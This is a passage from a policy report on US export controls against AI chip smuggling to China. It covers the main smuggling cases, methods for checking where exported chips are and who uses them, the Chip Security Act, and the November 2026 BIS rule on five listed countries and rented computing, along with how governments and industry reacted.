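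| Earthmade, 2023 to 2024 | Over $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | No | Owner arrested and charged |
| Super Micro | Over $2.5 billion | Taiwan, then another company | No for Taiwan | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |
| Singapore server case | Under investigation | Singapore | No | Four people and four companies charged |

None of these cases involves a known route through the Gulf, Central Asia or Vietnam, where local buyers had needed licences since November 2023. This supports the view that smugglers prefer countries where they can order chips without applying to BIS. A trader in Malaysia had to convince only the seller that an order was genuine, while a trader in the UAE would also have had to convince US officials, who could limit the quantity or refuse.

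The pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because the countries where exports required a licence had far fewer chips to steal or resell. Microsoft's licences for the UAE before 2025, for example, covered only about 6,800 H100-equivalents. Investigators may also have looked hardest at Southeast Asia, where they already suspected a problem. A licence requirement would not necessarily have exposed a false buyer, since someone willing to deceive Super Micro might also deceive BIS.

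The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for large orders in Malaysia and Singapore from 15 May 2025, but BIS did not enforce it. Megaspeed's $804 million order and the last months of the alleged Los Angeles shipments came after that date.

For rented chips, the data centre's location mattered mainly because of licence conditions. Microsoft's licence for the UAE barred users in China, but owners in Malaysia had no licence that BIS could attach such a condition to.

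## Checking where exported chips are and who uses them

Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in the best-known smuggling cases, investigators traced the servers through shipping and payment records months or years later. By then, BIS could punish the people involved but had little hope of getting the chips back. Caps, deals and licences all work better if smuggling is detected sooner.

Avellar and Grunewald assess ten ways to check on exported chips, and think each could be in place within about a year. Some show where the chips are, while others show who is buying or using them and for what purpose. BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor could carry out most of these checks.

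| Check | Effectiveness | Already in use? | How intrusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Similar checks exist | Not intrusive |
| On-site inspection | High | Yes | Very |
| Inspection by fixed video camera | Medium | Similar checks exist | Somewhat, during set-up |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Similar checks exist | Somewhat |
| Random requests to return a chip | High | No | Somewhat |
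| Location check by signal delay | High | No | Not intrusive |
| Thorough customer screening | Medium | Yes | Not intrusive |
| Audit of an exporter's screening | Medium | Similar checks exist | Not intrusive |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | Similar checks exist | Not intrusive |
| Audit of computing power supplied to customers | Medium | No | Somewhat |

The effectiveness ratings describe how reliably a check would catch well-funded organisations linked to a state, firms that buy through shell companies, and brokers that exist to resell chips. The ratings are based on Avellar and Grunewald's judgement, not on tests.

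### Paper records

A buyer's signed statement about who will use the chips is easy to collect and easy to fake. It is useful mainly for comparison with other records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips through the licence, the invoice, the carrier's tracking data and the log of the warehouse that received them. If the licence names a data centre in Johor and the carrier delivered to a freight company in Kuala Lumpur, BIS has a reason to ask questions.

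BIS already has the authority to review such documents, but it is unclear how systematically it does so. Language models could keep costs down by doing much of the reading. However, a competent smuggler can forge a complete set of papers. The method also works mainly for direct sales, because tracing resold chips would require records from small companies in several countries.

Comparing a customer's declared use with its business has the same weakness. A biology laboratory that orders an unusually large amount of computing power would stand out, but a smuggler can set up or buy a company for which a large order looks normal.

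### Inspections

An inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips and read their serial numbers, but BIS often has no list of what should be there to compare them with. Licence applications and export filings show how many chips a company has received over time, but not what it has now. Only validated end users have to keep inventory logs, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending this requirement to other companies.

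Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 10% of the chips at a large site are missing, a random sample of 30 serial numbers has about a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspector would need a sample of about 300 to reach 95%. Sampling is therefore much less likely to catch a smuggler who takes only a few chips from a large data centre.

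These odds hold only if the inspector can recognise a fake. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend checking the identity of everyone present against names supplied beforehand, inspecting labels for tampering, and testing that the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and have it prove its identity with the secret key its manufacturer stored in it.

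Video is cheaper but easier to fool, since AI can now generate convincing live video of a server room. An auditor can make faking harder by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Each fixed camera should be in view of another, so that anyone who covers or moves one is filmed.

A third possibility is for BIS to choose serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office for inspection. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so this would add little work. One study of 1,056 A100s and H100s found that the operator replaced about 0.45% a year. BIS could also lend owners replacements for the chips they send in.

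But the flight from southern China to Malaysia takes only a few hours, so a well-organised smuggler might return a chip in time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring the use of a major courier company, which would make it harder to hide where the parcel came from. The US offices would need secure storage and staff who could spot a chip bearing another chip's serial number. BIS would also need a registry of chips and their owners, and none exists. To limit the cost, Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

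An inspection in Johor can show that chips are missing, but not which warehouse or Chinese data centre they went to. All these inspections share this problem, which nuclear inspectors also faced in Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, relied heavily on visits to known facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. It later began to use a much broader range of information about each country.

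### Too few inspectors

Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but labour-intensive. BIS has few staff to spare for it. In 2025 its budget for all controlled goods, not just chips, was $191 million, and the Center for a New American Security reported that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia.

Two visits a year to each of the 85 large Southeast Asian data centres in the New York Times count would mean 170 inspections for that officer, or more than three a week. That excludes visits to small buyers, resellers and warehouses, and the officer would also have to check exports of other goods.

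The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, more than twice its 2025 budget. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap, partly because BIS's technology is outdated. They would reserve on-site visits for high-risk exports and for cases where a cheaper check has found something odd.

They also want BIS to accredit private auditors, who could inspect many more sites than its own officers can. No accreditation system exists yet. If data centres chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors would have a reason not to find problems. BIS could reduce this risk by assigning the auditors itself and repeating some of their inspections.

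### Measuring distance by signal delay

To check a chip's location, a trusted server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. The signature shows which chip replied. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

In optical fibre, a signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Because it has to go there and back:

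maximum distance in kilometres = reply time in milliseconds × 200 ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that should be across the border in Johor, and the reply arrives after 8 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 800 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, in southern China, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even with a radio link that carried signals at nearly the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit would be 1,200 kilometres. The chip also needs time to compute its signature, so its real distance must be shorter still.

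A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen or on a busy network in Johor. BIS would have to repeat the test, try a closer server or send an inspector.

Network delays also help a smuggler who relays signals. The smuggler leaves a computer in Johor that receives the server's message, forwards it to the chip in China and passes back the signed answer. The relay cannot forge the signature, but it can hide some of the extra travel time. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate how much:

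hidden distance in kilometres = (slowest accepted reply − fastest honest reply, in milliseconds) × 100

If replies from chips in Johor take between 2 and 10 milliseconds and the server accepts anything up to 10, a smuggler can move a chip up to 800 kilometres away and relay its replies through Johor undetected. A relay from Shenzhen would add about 26 milliseconds, so the check would catch it. But Taiwan is less than 200 kilometres from mainland China at the nearest point, so a relay from the mainland might add only 2 milliseconds and go unnoticed. A simple location check would therefore work much better in Malaysia and Singapore than in Taiwan, where prosecutors say the Super Micro servers changed hands.

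Rajaraman and colleagues propose a more precise version that puts a 5G radio inside the chip's package, so that the reply does not pass through the owner's computer or the public internet. In their simulations, a fast type of 5G connection narrowed the spread of honest replies to 2.6 milliseconds, so a chip could be about 260 kilometres from its reported location without being detected. With ordinary 5G the spread was 39 milliseconds, which is too wide to be useful. The design would also stop a chip from computing if it failed its checks. But it needs new hardware and a private 5G cell at each site, and the simulation assumed that the cell carried no other traffic.

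The simpler version can use features that advanced chips already have. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a basic prototype for the H100. They put the cost at under $1 million for the firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip), plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari, citing the same earlier study, gives a total below $1 million over several years. Either amount is tiny for a company of Nvidia's size.

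The method works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so it would not detect servers that disappear between the factory and the data centre. A smuggler could also take over one of the trusted servers and falsify its measurements. To counter evasion, Avellar and Grunewald propose a registry that ties each chip to an approved site, and many trusted servers near high-risk countries. The registry would also let BIS see when a chip that should have replied has not.

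### Nvidia's optional software

Nvidia has developed software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays between the chip and Nvidia's servers. Avellar and Grunewald say it will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. It is part of a service that helps data centre owners manage their chips, and customers choose whether to install it.

As Rajaraman and colleagues note, the owner can also disable or remove the software. A smuggler would not install it. It could still help an honest company find stolen servers or show BIS that its chips are where they should be. To catch dishonest buyers, BIS would have to make such checks a condition of sale and follow up when a chip stopped responding.

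### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require something like this. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the policy group American Compass.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's own staff told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is second-hand, but it fits with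 Nvidia's ongoing work on the technology.

In June 2026 the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a version of it as an addition to the annual defence bill. The text of Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Secretary one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre chips. Despite the name, this does not have to be on the chip. The options are:

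- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- signed statements from a US company, its subsidiary or another company the Secretary considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks by signal delay
- any other method that the Secretary thinks would give significant confidence.

The Secretary could require different checks in different regions and from different companies, so BIS could demand signal checks from a reseller in Malaysia but accept signed statements from Microsoft in Ireland. The Secretary would also report to Congress on whether BIS could relax export rules for some countries if their chips had these protections. Looser rules would give buyers a reason to accept the protections.

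Huizenga's text also does not direct the Secretary to require physical changes to hardware, a "kill switch" that disables a chip remotely, or software that stops a chip from working outside an approved area. The government could learn that a chip was in China but not turn it off. Ansari explains that this may be the practical choice because remote disabling still needs research and many countries would object to giving Washington such power over their data centres. The Secretary could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

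The bill has become weaker in some respects. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, finds that the main deadline grew from 180 days in the original to a year in the March version. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could have time to prepare. The version that Rehman quotes required companies to tell BIS when a check failed to confirm a chip's location. Huizenga's June text makes this duty optional, since the final rule "may include" it. Without it, Nvidia and its customer might be the only ones who know that a check failed.

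On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the bill as part of a group of bills on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill five days later. It takes language from the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions amid* (2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the defence bill has new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote that week.

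As of 9 December, the measure was not law. If Congress passes it that month with the deadline in the June text, companies may not have to comply until December 2027. Under that text, the requirement would also apply when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred, so it would do little about chips already installed in Southeast Asia unless they moved again.

### Finding out who uses the chips

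The main question about Megaspeed's leases in Malaysia was who used the chips, which a location check would not have shown. Every chip there could have been where it was supposed to be while Alibaba's subsidiary used it.

Customer screening deals with this more directly. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, the seller collects the buyer's registration number, the shareholdings of its parent companies and owners, its directors' names, its data centre addresses and its intended use of the chips. Software then checks these details against US sanctions and export control lists and searches company records for hidden links. Such software is already on sale, so BIS could require it for high-risk orders fairly quickly.

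The results of a check on a buyer depend on the underlying records, which may be old or incomplete in exactly the places where people hide ownership. The check also describes the buyer only at the time of the sale, so a company that passes in January can have a new Chinese parent by June. Avellar and Grunewald would add independent audits of the seller's checks and a system that compares those checks with licences and shipments. BIS could then see, for example, that a reseller had shipped 2,000 chips to a customer without filing a report on that customer.

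For rented chips, the data centre has better information than the chipmaker. It has records of what each customer used and paid for, and Ansari rates monitoring based on such records as ready to use now. An auditor could use them to calculate each customer's total:

total operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds of use × number of chips

A customer that rented 1,000 H100s for 30 days and ran them at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would perform about 10^24 operations, 1% of the 10^26 threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that data centres report such totals to BIS or an auditor twice a year. A customer could avoid attention by renting from ten companies instead of one, so the data centres would have to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

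These totals do not show what the customer was doing. Ansari reports that software could identify AI training across ten types of model with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who try to disguise their work. Some of the most dangerous uses, such as helping to develop a weapon, may also need too little computing power to stand out.

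Reports from licence holders are most useful when BIS can compare them with information the company does not control, such as a supplier's invoices or the data centre's electricity use. Regular reports can also serve as evidence in a later case against the company if they are false.

### What partner governments can do

US officials have no police powers abroad, so they cannot force their way into a foreign warehouse, seize servers or arrest the owner. When BIS agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025, Singaporean police went with them.

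The host country's government can also stop a shipment before it leaves. On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that, effective immediately, anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or sending them through the country, would need a permit. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they know or reasonably suspect that the chips will be misused. The ministry said the rule would close a gap while it considered adding the chips to its regular list of controlled goods.

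Before then, a trader who moved Nvidia servers from Malaysia to China might have broken American law without clearly breaking Malaysia's. The permit rule gives Malaysian customs officers grounds to act under their own country's law. But a smuggler who labels the servers as ordinary computers will not apply for a permit, so Malaysia still has to inspect cargo. Its government also has to want to find violations, even though finding them could embarrass an industry that has brought the country billions of dollars of investment.

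Singapore has relied more on its laws against fraud. Its government said in February 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. It also said that it expected companies in Singapore to take those controls into account and would not tolerate deception. Prosecutors charged the first three people in the server case that month. The prosecutors have to prove that the defendants lied to suppliers about who would use the servers, which may be easier than proving that particular chips reached China.

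Partner governments also have better trade records. Ansari cites research showing that customs data can reveal which countries chips secretly pass through. The United States can see what American companies say they ship to Malaysia, while Malaysian customs can compare this with what arrived and what left again. If the two governments routinely shared these records, they could find suspicious companies without inspecting every data centre.

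Malaysia's permits and Singapore's fraud cases do little about remote access, however, because a Chinese company can rent chips in Johor without exporting anything or lying to a supplier.

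## The November 2026 rule: five listed countries and a limit on rented computing

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The same rule requires a licence for chips going into a data centre anywhere in the world that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS also used the rule to delete most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after announcing that it would.

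BIS released the rule on 16 November, while Congress and the press were asking how Megaspeed had obtained so many Nvidia chips. It is an interim final rule, so BIS put it into force before taking comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. According to Johnson, the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who said they had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau. BIS staff still have to interpret the rule and decide on the licences.

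### Licences for five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the same reason for listing all five countries, a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Until 18 November, a local company in any of them could order H100s without anyone applying to BIS for a licence. Now the seller needs one, and so does anyone who later re-exports the chips or transfers them within the country. For example, a Malaysian distributor needs a licence to sell servers to a Malaysian data centre. That could help against false buyers, who are hardest to spot when they order from small resellers.

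The public evidence is much stronger for some of these countries than for others. US prosecutors say smuggled servers passed through Malaysia and Singapore. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) cites a newspaper report that officials who raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary found unused server racks with no AI chips in them, which suggests that nobody ever installed the chips there. Megaspeed also planned to put servers in Bangkok. But none of the main US smuggling cases is known to involve Brazil.

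Taiwan is not on the list, although the Super Micro servers allegedly went through it and were worth more than those in any other case. It may have been left off because it makes most of the chips, and a licence requirement there could disrupt production. Brazilian companies face the same requirement as Malaysian ones, though the public evidence about Brazil is much weaker. BIS may have evidence about Brazil that it has not published.

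The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This power should let BIS react faster if smugglers move to the Philippines, for example. But BIS would still be responding to diversion that had begun, as it was when it extended the list in 2023.

### The exemption for American companies

The five-country requirement does not apply if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. Morrison Foerster says whoever exports or transfers the chips must report on these shipments, and Stan adds that the reports are monthly.

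*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) points out that this creates two classes of data centre company in Singapore. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can keep bringing in chips without a licence, while local companies and those from other foreign countries have to apply for one. Even a Japanese or German company needs a licence for Singapore, a requirement it could have avoided under the AI Diffusion Rule by becoming a universal validated end user.

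The security argument for the exemption, as for American operators in the Gulf, is that American companies have a lot to lose if servers disappear. US officials can also question their managers and seize their records without another government's help. But the exemption gives American companies a commercial advantage over local competitors, as Harithas expected the AI Diffusion Rule to do.

The exemption also gives smugglers a reason to set up front companies in the United States, where several defendants in the current cases already lived. Such a company could order chips for a supposed data centre in Malaysia and avoid the licence application. BIS could compare the monthly reports with what it found on site, and US police could arrest the owner, but these measures would help mostly after the chips had gone.

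### The limit on renting

The second requirement applies in every country. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Indirect access counts too, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the limit by renting through a Singaporean intermediary.

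The table converts the threshold into chips.

| Chip | Assumed TPP | Most chips without a licence | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | About 95 servers of 8 chips |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | About 42 servers of 8 chips |
| GB300 class | 60,000 | 200 | Fewer than 3 racks of 72 chips |

The GB300 figure is the least certain, because the 60,000 TPP comes from Harithas's rounded estimates.

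This threshold is low compared with what the largest AI developers use. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 757 H100s need about 1.1 megawatts, less than 0.2% of the capacity that ByteDance was expected to lease in Malaysia by 2027. The larger of Apex's two deposits with Megaspeed appears to cover about 130 times the threshold. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore restricts companies training leading models, but a Chinese start-up can still rent 300 H100s to adapt an existing model.

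Morrison Foerster says the limit applies to the total computing power a data centre supplies to such companies, so ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would together exceed it. The limit also covers "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. An operator that rents 300 H100s to Chinese companies at each of three linked sites needs a licence for more chips because the total of 900 is over the limit, but each site would be under it if they were not linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they supply to Chinese customers from the rest.

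A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, for a total of 7,000, which is nearly the computing power that OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. Training one large model across ten unconnected sites would be difficult, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Running finished models, known as inference, would be much easier, because each site could serve users independently. The limit covers both uses, but it is therefore stronger against training than against inference.

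The November 2026 rule covers inference as well as training. This is a major change from the AI Diffusion Rule, which explicitly let validated end users rent chips to Chinese companies for inference. The Bureau of Industry and Security now targets computing power that companies can use for "training or running" advanced models. With one exception, an operator does not have to determine whether its customer is training a model or running one.

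### Recommender systems

The exception is for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which video a social media app plays next. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Garekar calls the exemption narrow and gives TikTok's local operations as an example.

The exemption may be narrow in law but still cover a lot of computing power. ByteDance's business depends on recommending videos, and it is one of the largest Chinese users of data centres in Southeast Asia. The exemption also brings back the problem of finding out what a customer is doing. A customer could use the same chips to recommend videos in the evening and train a language model overnight, and an operator relying on the exemption would need some way to tell these uses apart.

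### What the exporter has to know

Like the ownership test of 2023, the limit on renting depends on the exporter's knowledge. It applies only if Nvidia or a server company knows, when it makes the sale, that the data centre will serve Chinese companies above the threshold. BIS expects exporters and data centres to investigate customers thoroughly, including whether people in D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control them.

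That investigation is wider than the licence test, which depends on where a company's headquarters and ultimate parent are. A Singaporean company with Chinese founders can still pass the test, but its data centre operator now has to look into who controls it. If a manager in Beijing makes all the decisions, the operator can hardly claim later that it saw no warning signs.

Exporters cannot rely on the usual *de minimis* exception, which exempts foreign products with a small share of controlled American content from US export rules. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule still applies to a covered chip after someone builds it into a foreign product. A server maker in Taiwan, for example, cannot avoid the limit by adding enough non-American parts.

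BIS judges applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that a Chinese company's subsidiary faces when buying the same chips abroad. Under another case-by-case policy, BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell to China by May 2026. The November rule may therefore work more as a way for officials to see large rentals and choose which to allow than as a ban on them.

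### Chips already in a data centre

A data centre could buy chips to serve Malaysian banks and start renting them to Alibaba a year later. Under the rule, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the change then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase. The rule therefore covers changes that a check made only at the time of sale would miss. But BIS still has to find out about the change, most likely from the data centre's own records or a former employee.

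The rule gives providers of existing services 90 days to obtain a licence. A data centre that already supplied more than the threshold to such companies before 19 November must obtain one by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Some early news reports described the 90 days as a delay before the whole rule took effect, or as extra time for pending chip sales. Chip shipments already on their way had a separate 30-day period, under certain conditions.

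The deadline is tight because operators have to obtain the licence by then, not just apply for it. Nvidia says the review of its H200 sales to China took more than half a year. If BIS is equally slow with these licences, an operator that applied promptly could still have no answer by February. It would then have to cut off a large customer or risk its future chip supply.

The threat matters most to operators that plan to buy more chips soon. A company that wants to install the next generation in 2027 has good reason to comply, but one that has just filled its building with GB300s could keep serving Alibaba for several years without buying more. BIS cannot switch those chips off, though it could put the company on the Entity List.

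### Were the earlier rentals legal?

BIS had long held that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this view to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Wiley concludes that, before November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centres from serving customers in countries where the chips themselves would have needed a licence. Garekar likewise writes that data centres in the region could legally provide computing power to companies like Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes one exception, the training of models for military uses, which BIS had warned about in May 2025.

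Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements in the new rule about the legal status of earlier data centres open to challenge. BIS calls the limit on renting "a logical extension of existing controls" and points out that exporters already needed a licence to supply chips "for" companies with a D:5 or Macau parent. If a data centre ordered servers because Alibaba wanted them, and paid for them with Alibaba's deposits, officials could argue that the chips were for Alibaba and therefore already needed a licence.

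This argument is weak for an ordinary rental, in which a data centre buys its own chips and rents them to any customer. BIS's own opinions support the operator in that case, and BIS would have had much less need for a new rule if the old ones had already covered such rentals. The argument is stronger when one Chinese customer chose and largely financed the machines. This distinction could decide whether a company faces penalties for past business or only has to change what it does now.

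In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance that let "bona fide operators" keep using chips they already had. But the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) observed that the guidance did not define a bona fide operator, so a data centre that mainly served one Chinese company could not be sure that it qualified.

BIS's power to regulate renting is also less clear than its power over shipments. The think tank IAPS's paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* says US export controls did not clearly cover chips rented through the cloud. The House has passed a bill that would settle BIS's authority. IAPS thinks the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly and wants the Senate to broaden it. The November rule avoids part of this problem by controlling the supply of chips to the data centre instead of the rental contract. It is most open to legal challenge when no chip moves,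 for example when an operator takes on a new customer and BIS treats this as a transfer. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing the old view of cloud computing without fully overturning it.

### What BIS removed and what it kept

The rule formally deletes the worldwide licence requirement of January 2025, restores the older requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and adds the five new countries to it. Buyers in Kazakhstan or Egypt will notice little difference, because BIS had kept enforcing the requirement for their countries. BIS had not been enforcing it for buyers in France and Poland, so for them the change brings the law into line with practice.

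The caps on countries and companies ended when BIS removed the licence requirement they depended on. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also removed several licence exceptions and the export category for AI model weights, which ends the special control on unpublished models.

BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule: the exception for chips moving through the supply chain and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The limit on renting depends on that reach, because without it BIS would have much less power over a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a server company ships to a Polish data centre with Chinese customers.

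The table shows how the requirements combine for an order of 1,000 H100s, or about 15.8 million TPP. It omits restrictions on particular buyers.

| Buyer | Who will use the chips | Licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company in Poland | European companies | No |
| Polish company in Poland | A Chinese company, which rents them all | Yes, because of the customer |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Malaysian companies | Yes, because of the country |
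| American company in Malaysia | American companies | No, but the exporter must report |
| American company in Malaysia | A Chinese company, which rents them all | Yes, because of the customer |
| Kazakh company in Kazakhstan | Kazakh companies | Yes, because of the country |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Poland | The subsidiary | Yes, because of the parent |

The rule also makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that a customer's advanced chip is not a restricted AI chip, if the designer comes from a country that faces a licence requirement.

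### Penalties for countries that tolerate evasion

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. It threatens them, and the people and companies involved, with:

- restrictions on imports into the United States
- new licence requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status in the US export control system
- Entity List designations for the people and companies involved
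- temporary bans on exports to those people and companies.

Import restrictions could hurt Malaysia or Thailand far more than a shortage of AI chips, because both countries sell large amounts of electronics to the United States. The threat of restrictions gives their governments a reason to inspect cargo and question data centre operators. It also makes it riskier for Malaysia to leave its own permit rule unenforced.

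However, the threat could discourage governments from looking for smugglers. A government that exposes a smuggling network also produces evidence that smugglers were using its territory, and Washington could treat that evidence as a sign that the government tolerated them.

### How the listed countries responded

In a joint statement on 17 November, two Singaporean ministries said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and discussing its scope with US officials. They did not publicly reject Singapore's listing. According to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), their work included exploring how to give Singaporean companies "trusted access" to chips. The ministries did not explain what this access would involve. It could be anything from faster licences to an exemption for approved companies, like the one BIS gave G42.

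The ministries called Singapore a trusted business hub and said they did not condone companies using their ties to it to get around other countries' laws. Garekar reports that the Ministry of Home Affairs was more critical of Washington, saying the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help Singapore's investigations despite repeated requests, especially in the Super Micro case. If so, the United States has listed Singapore as a diversion risk while holding back evidence that Singapore says it needs to prosecute.

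Malaysia's government had more money at stake. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and analysts warned that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Three days before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips and, if so, whether lawfully. On 18 November, the government said data centres had to comply with the US rules.

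Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim then discussed the matter with President Trump on the sidelines of a summit of Southeast Asian leaders in Manila. He also raised it with Secretary of State Marco Rubio and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. On 1 December, Anwar told parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies making chips there export them only to the United States. He rejected a similar restriction on companies from China or elsewhere, saying they must remain free to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)).

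Anwar's remarks are not quite an acceptance of the November rule. The rule's two main requirements concern the chips that Malaysian data centres receive and the customers who use them. Neither obliges companies to send chips made in Malaysia to the United States. Anwar may have been describing a demand from the wider trade talks, since he said the condition was subject to existing agreements. His remarks do not settle how a Malaysian data centre company will get its next chips, or whether it can keep its Chinese customers.

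Anwar said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. He also mentioned a $15 billion Google project. Google is exempt from the five-country requirement, so Malaysia could keep much of its American investment while its own companies waited for licences.

Thailand and Indonesia reacted more quietly. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country was "prepared" for the rule and would look more closely at data centres, because it did not want to become a hub for sending American goods on to China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect their operations and investment.

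Washington can list a country without its government's agreement, but this listing has already led to negotiations. Singapore wants easier access to chips, and Thailand is offering closer supervision. If Washington agrees to exempt companies in return for closer supervision, the listing could turn into a series of bilateral deals. Washington had not announced any such exemption by early December.

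### Industry, Congress and China

Data centre companies were still working out what the rule meant for them. Ang reports that Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American company Digital Realty, stressed that the rule was still interim. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. A small change in either could greatly affect a company with several sites. If BIS raised the threshold to 120 million TPP, an operator could rent about 7,600 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence.

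Garekar writes that the crackdown could "snuff out" the data centre boom in Southeast Asia. That is possible for operators that depend on one large Chinese customer, but less likely for the region as a whole, because American companies can keep expanding there without a licence and BIS can still approve local buyers and Chinese tenants. How fast BIS decides will matter a great deal to local companies that have borrowed to build.

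John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule an important step and said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Three days later, another House committee published licences for nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese companies. These were H200s and comparable AMD chips, which are not the newest generation. A Chinese company could now have permission to own H200s in Shanghai, while a company renting it computing power in Johor needed a new licence to supply it with more than 757 of them.

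China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The rule took effect two days later.

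## One data centre under each set of rules

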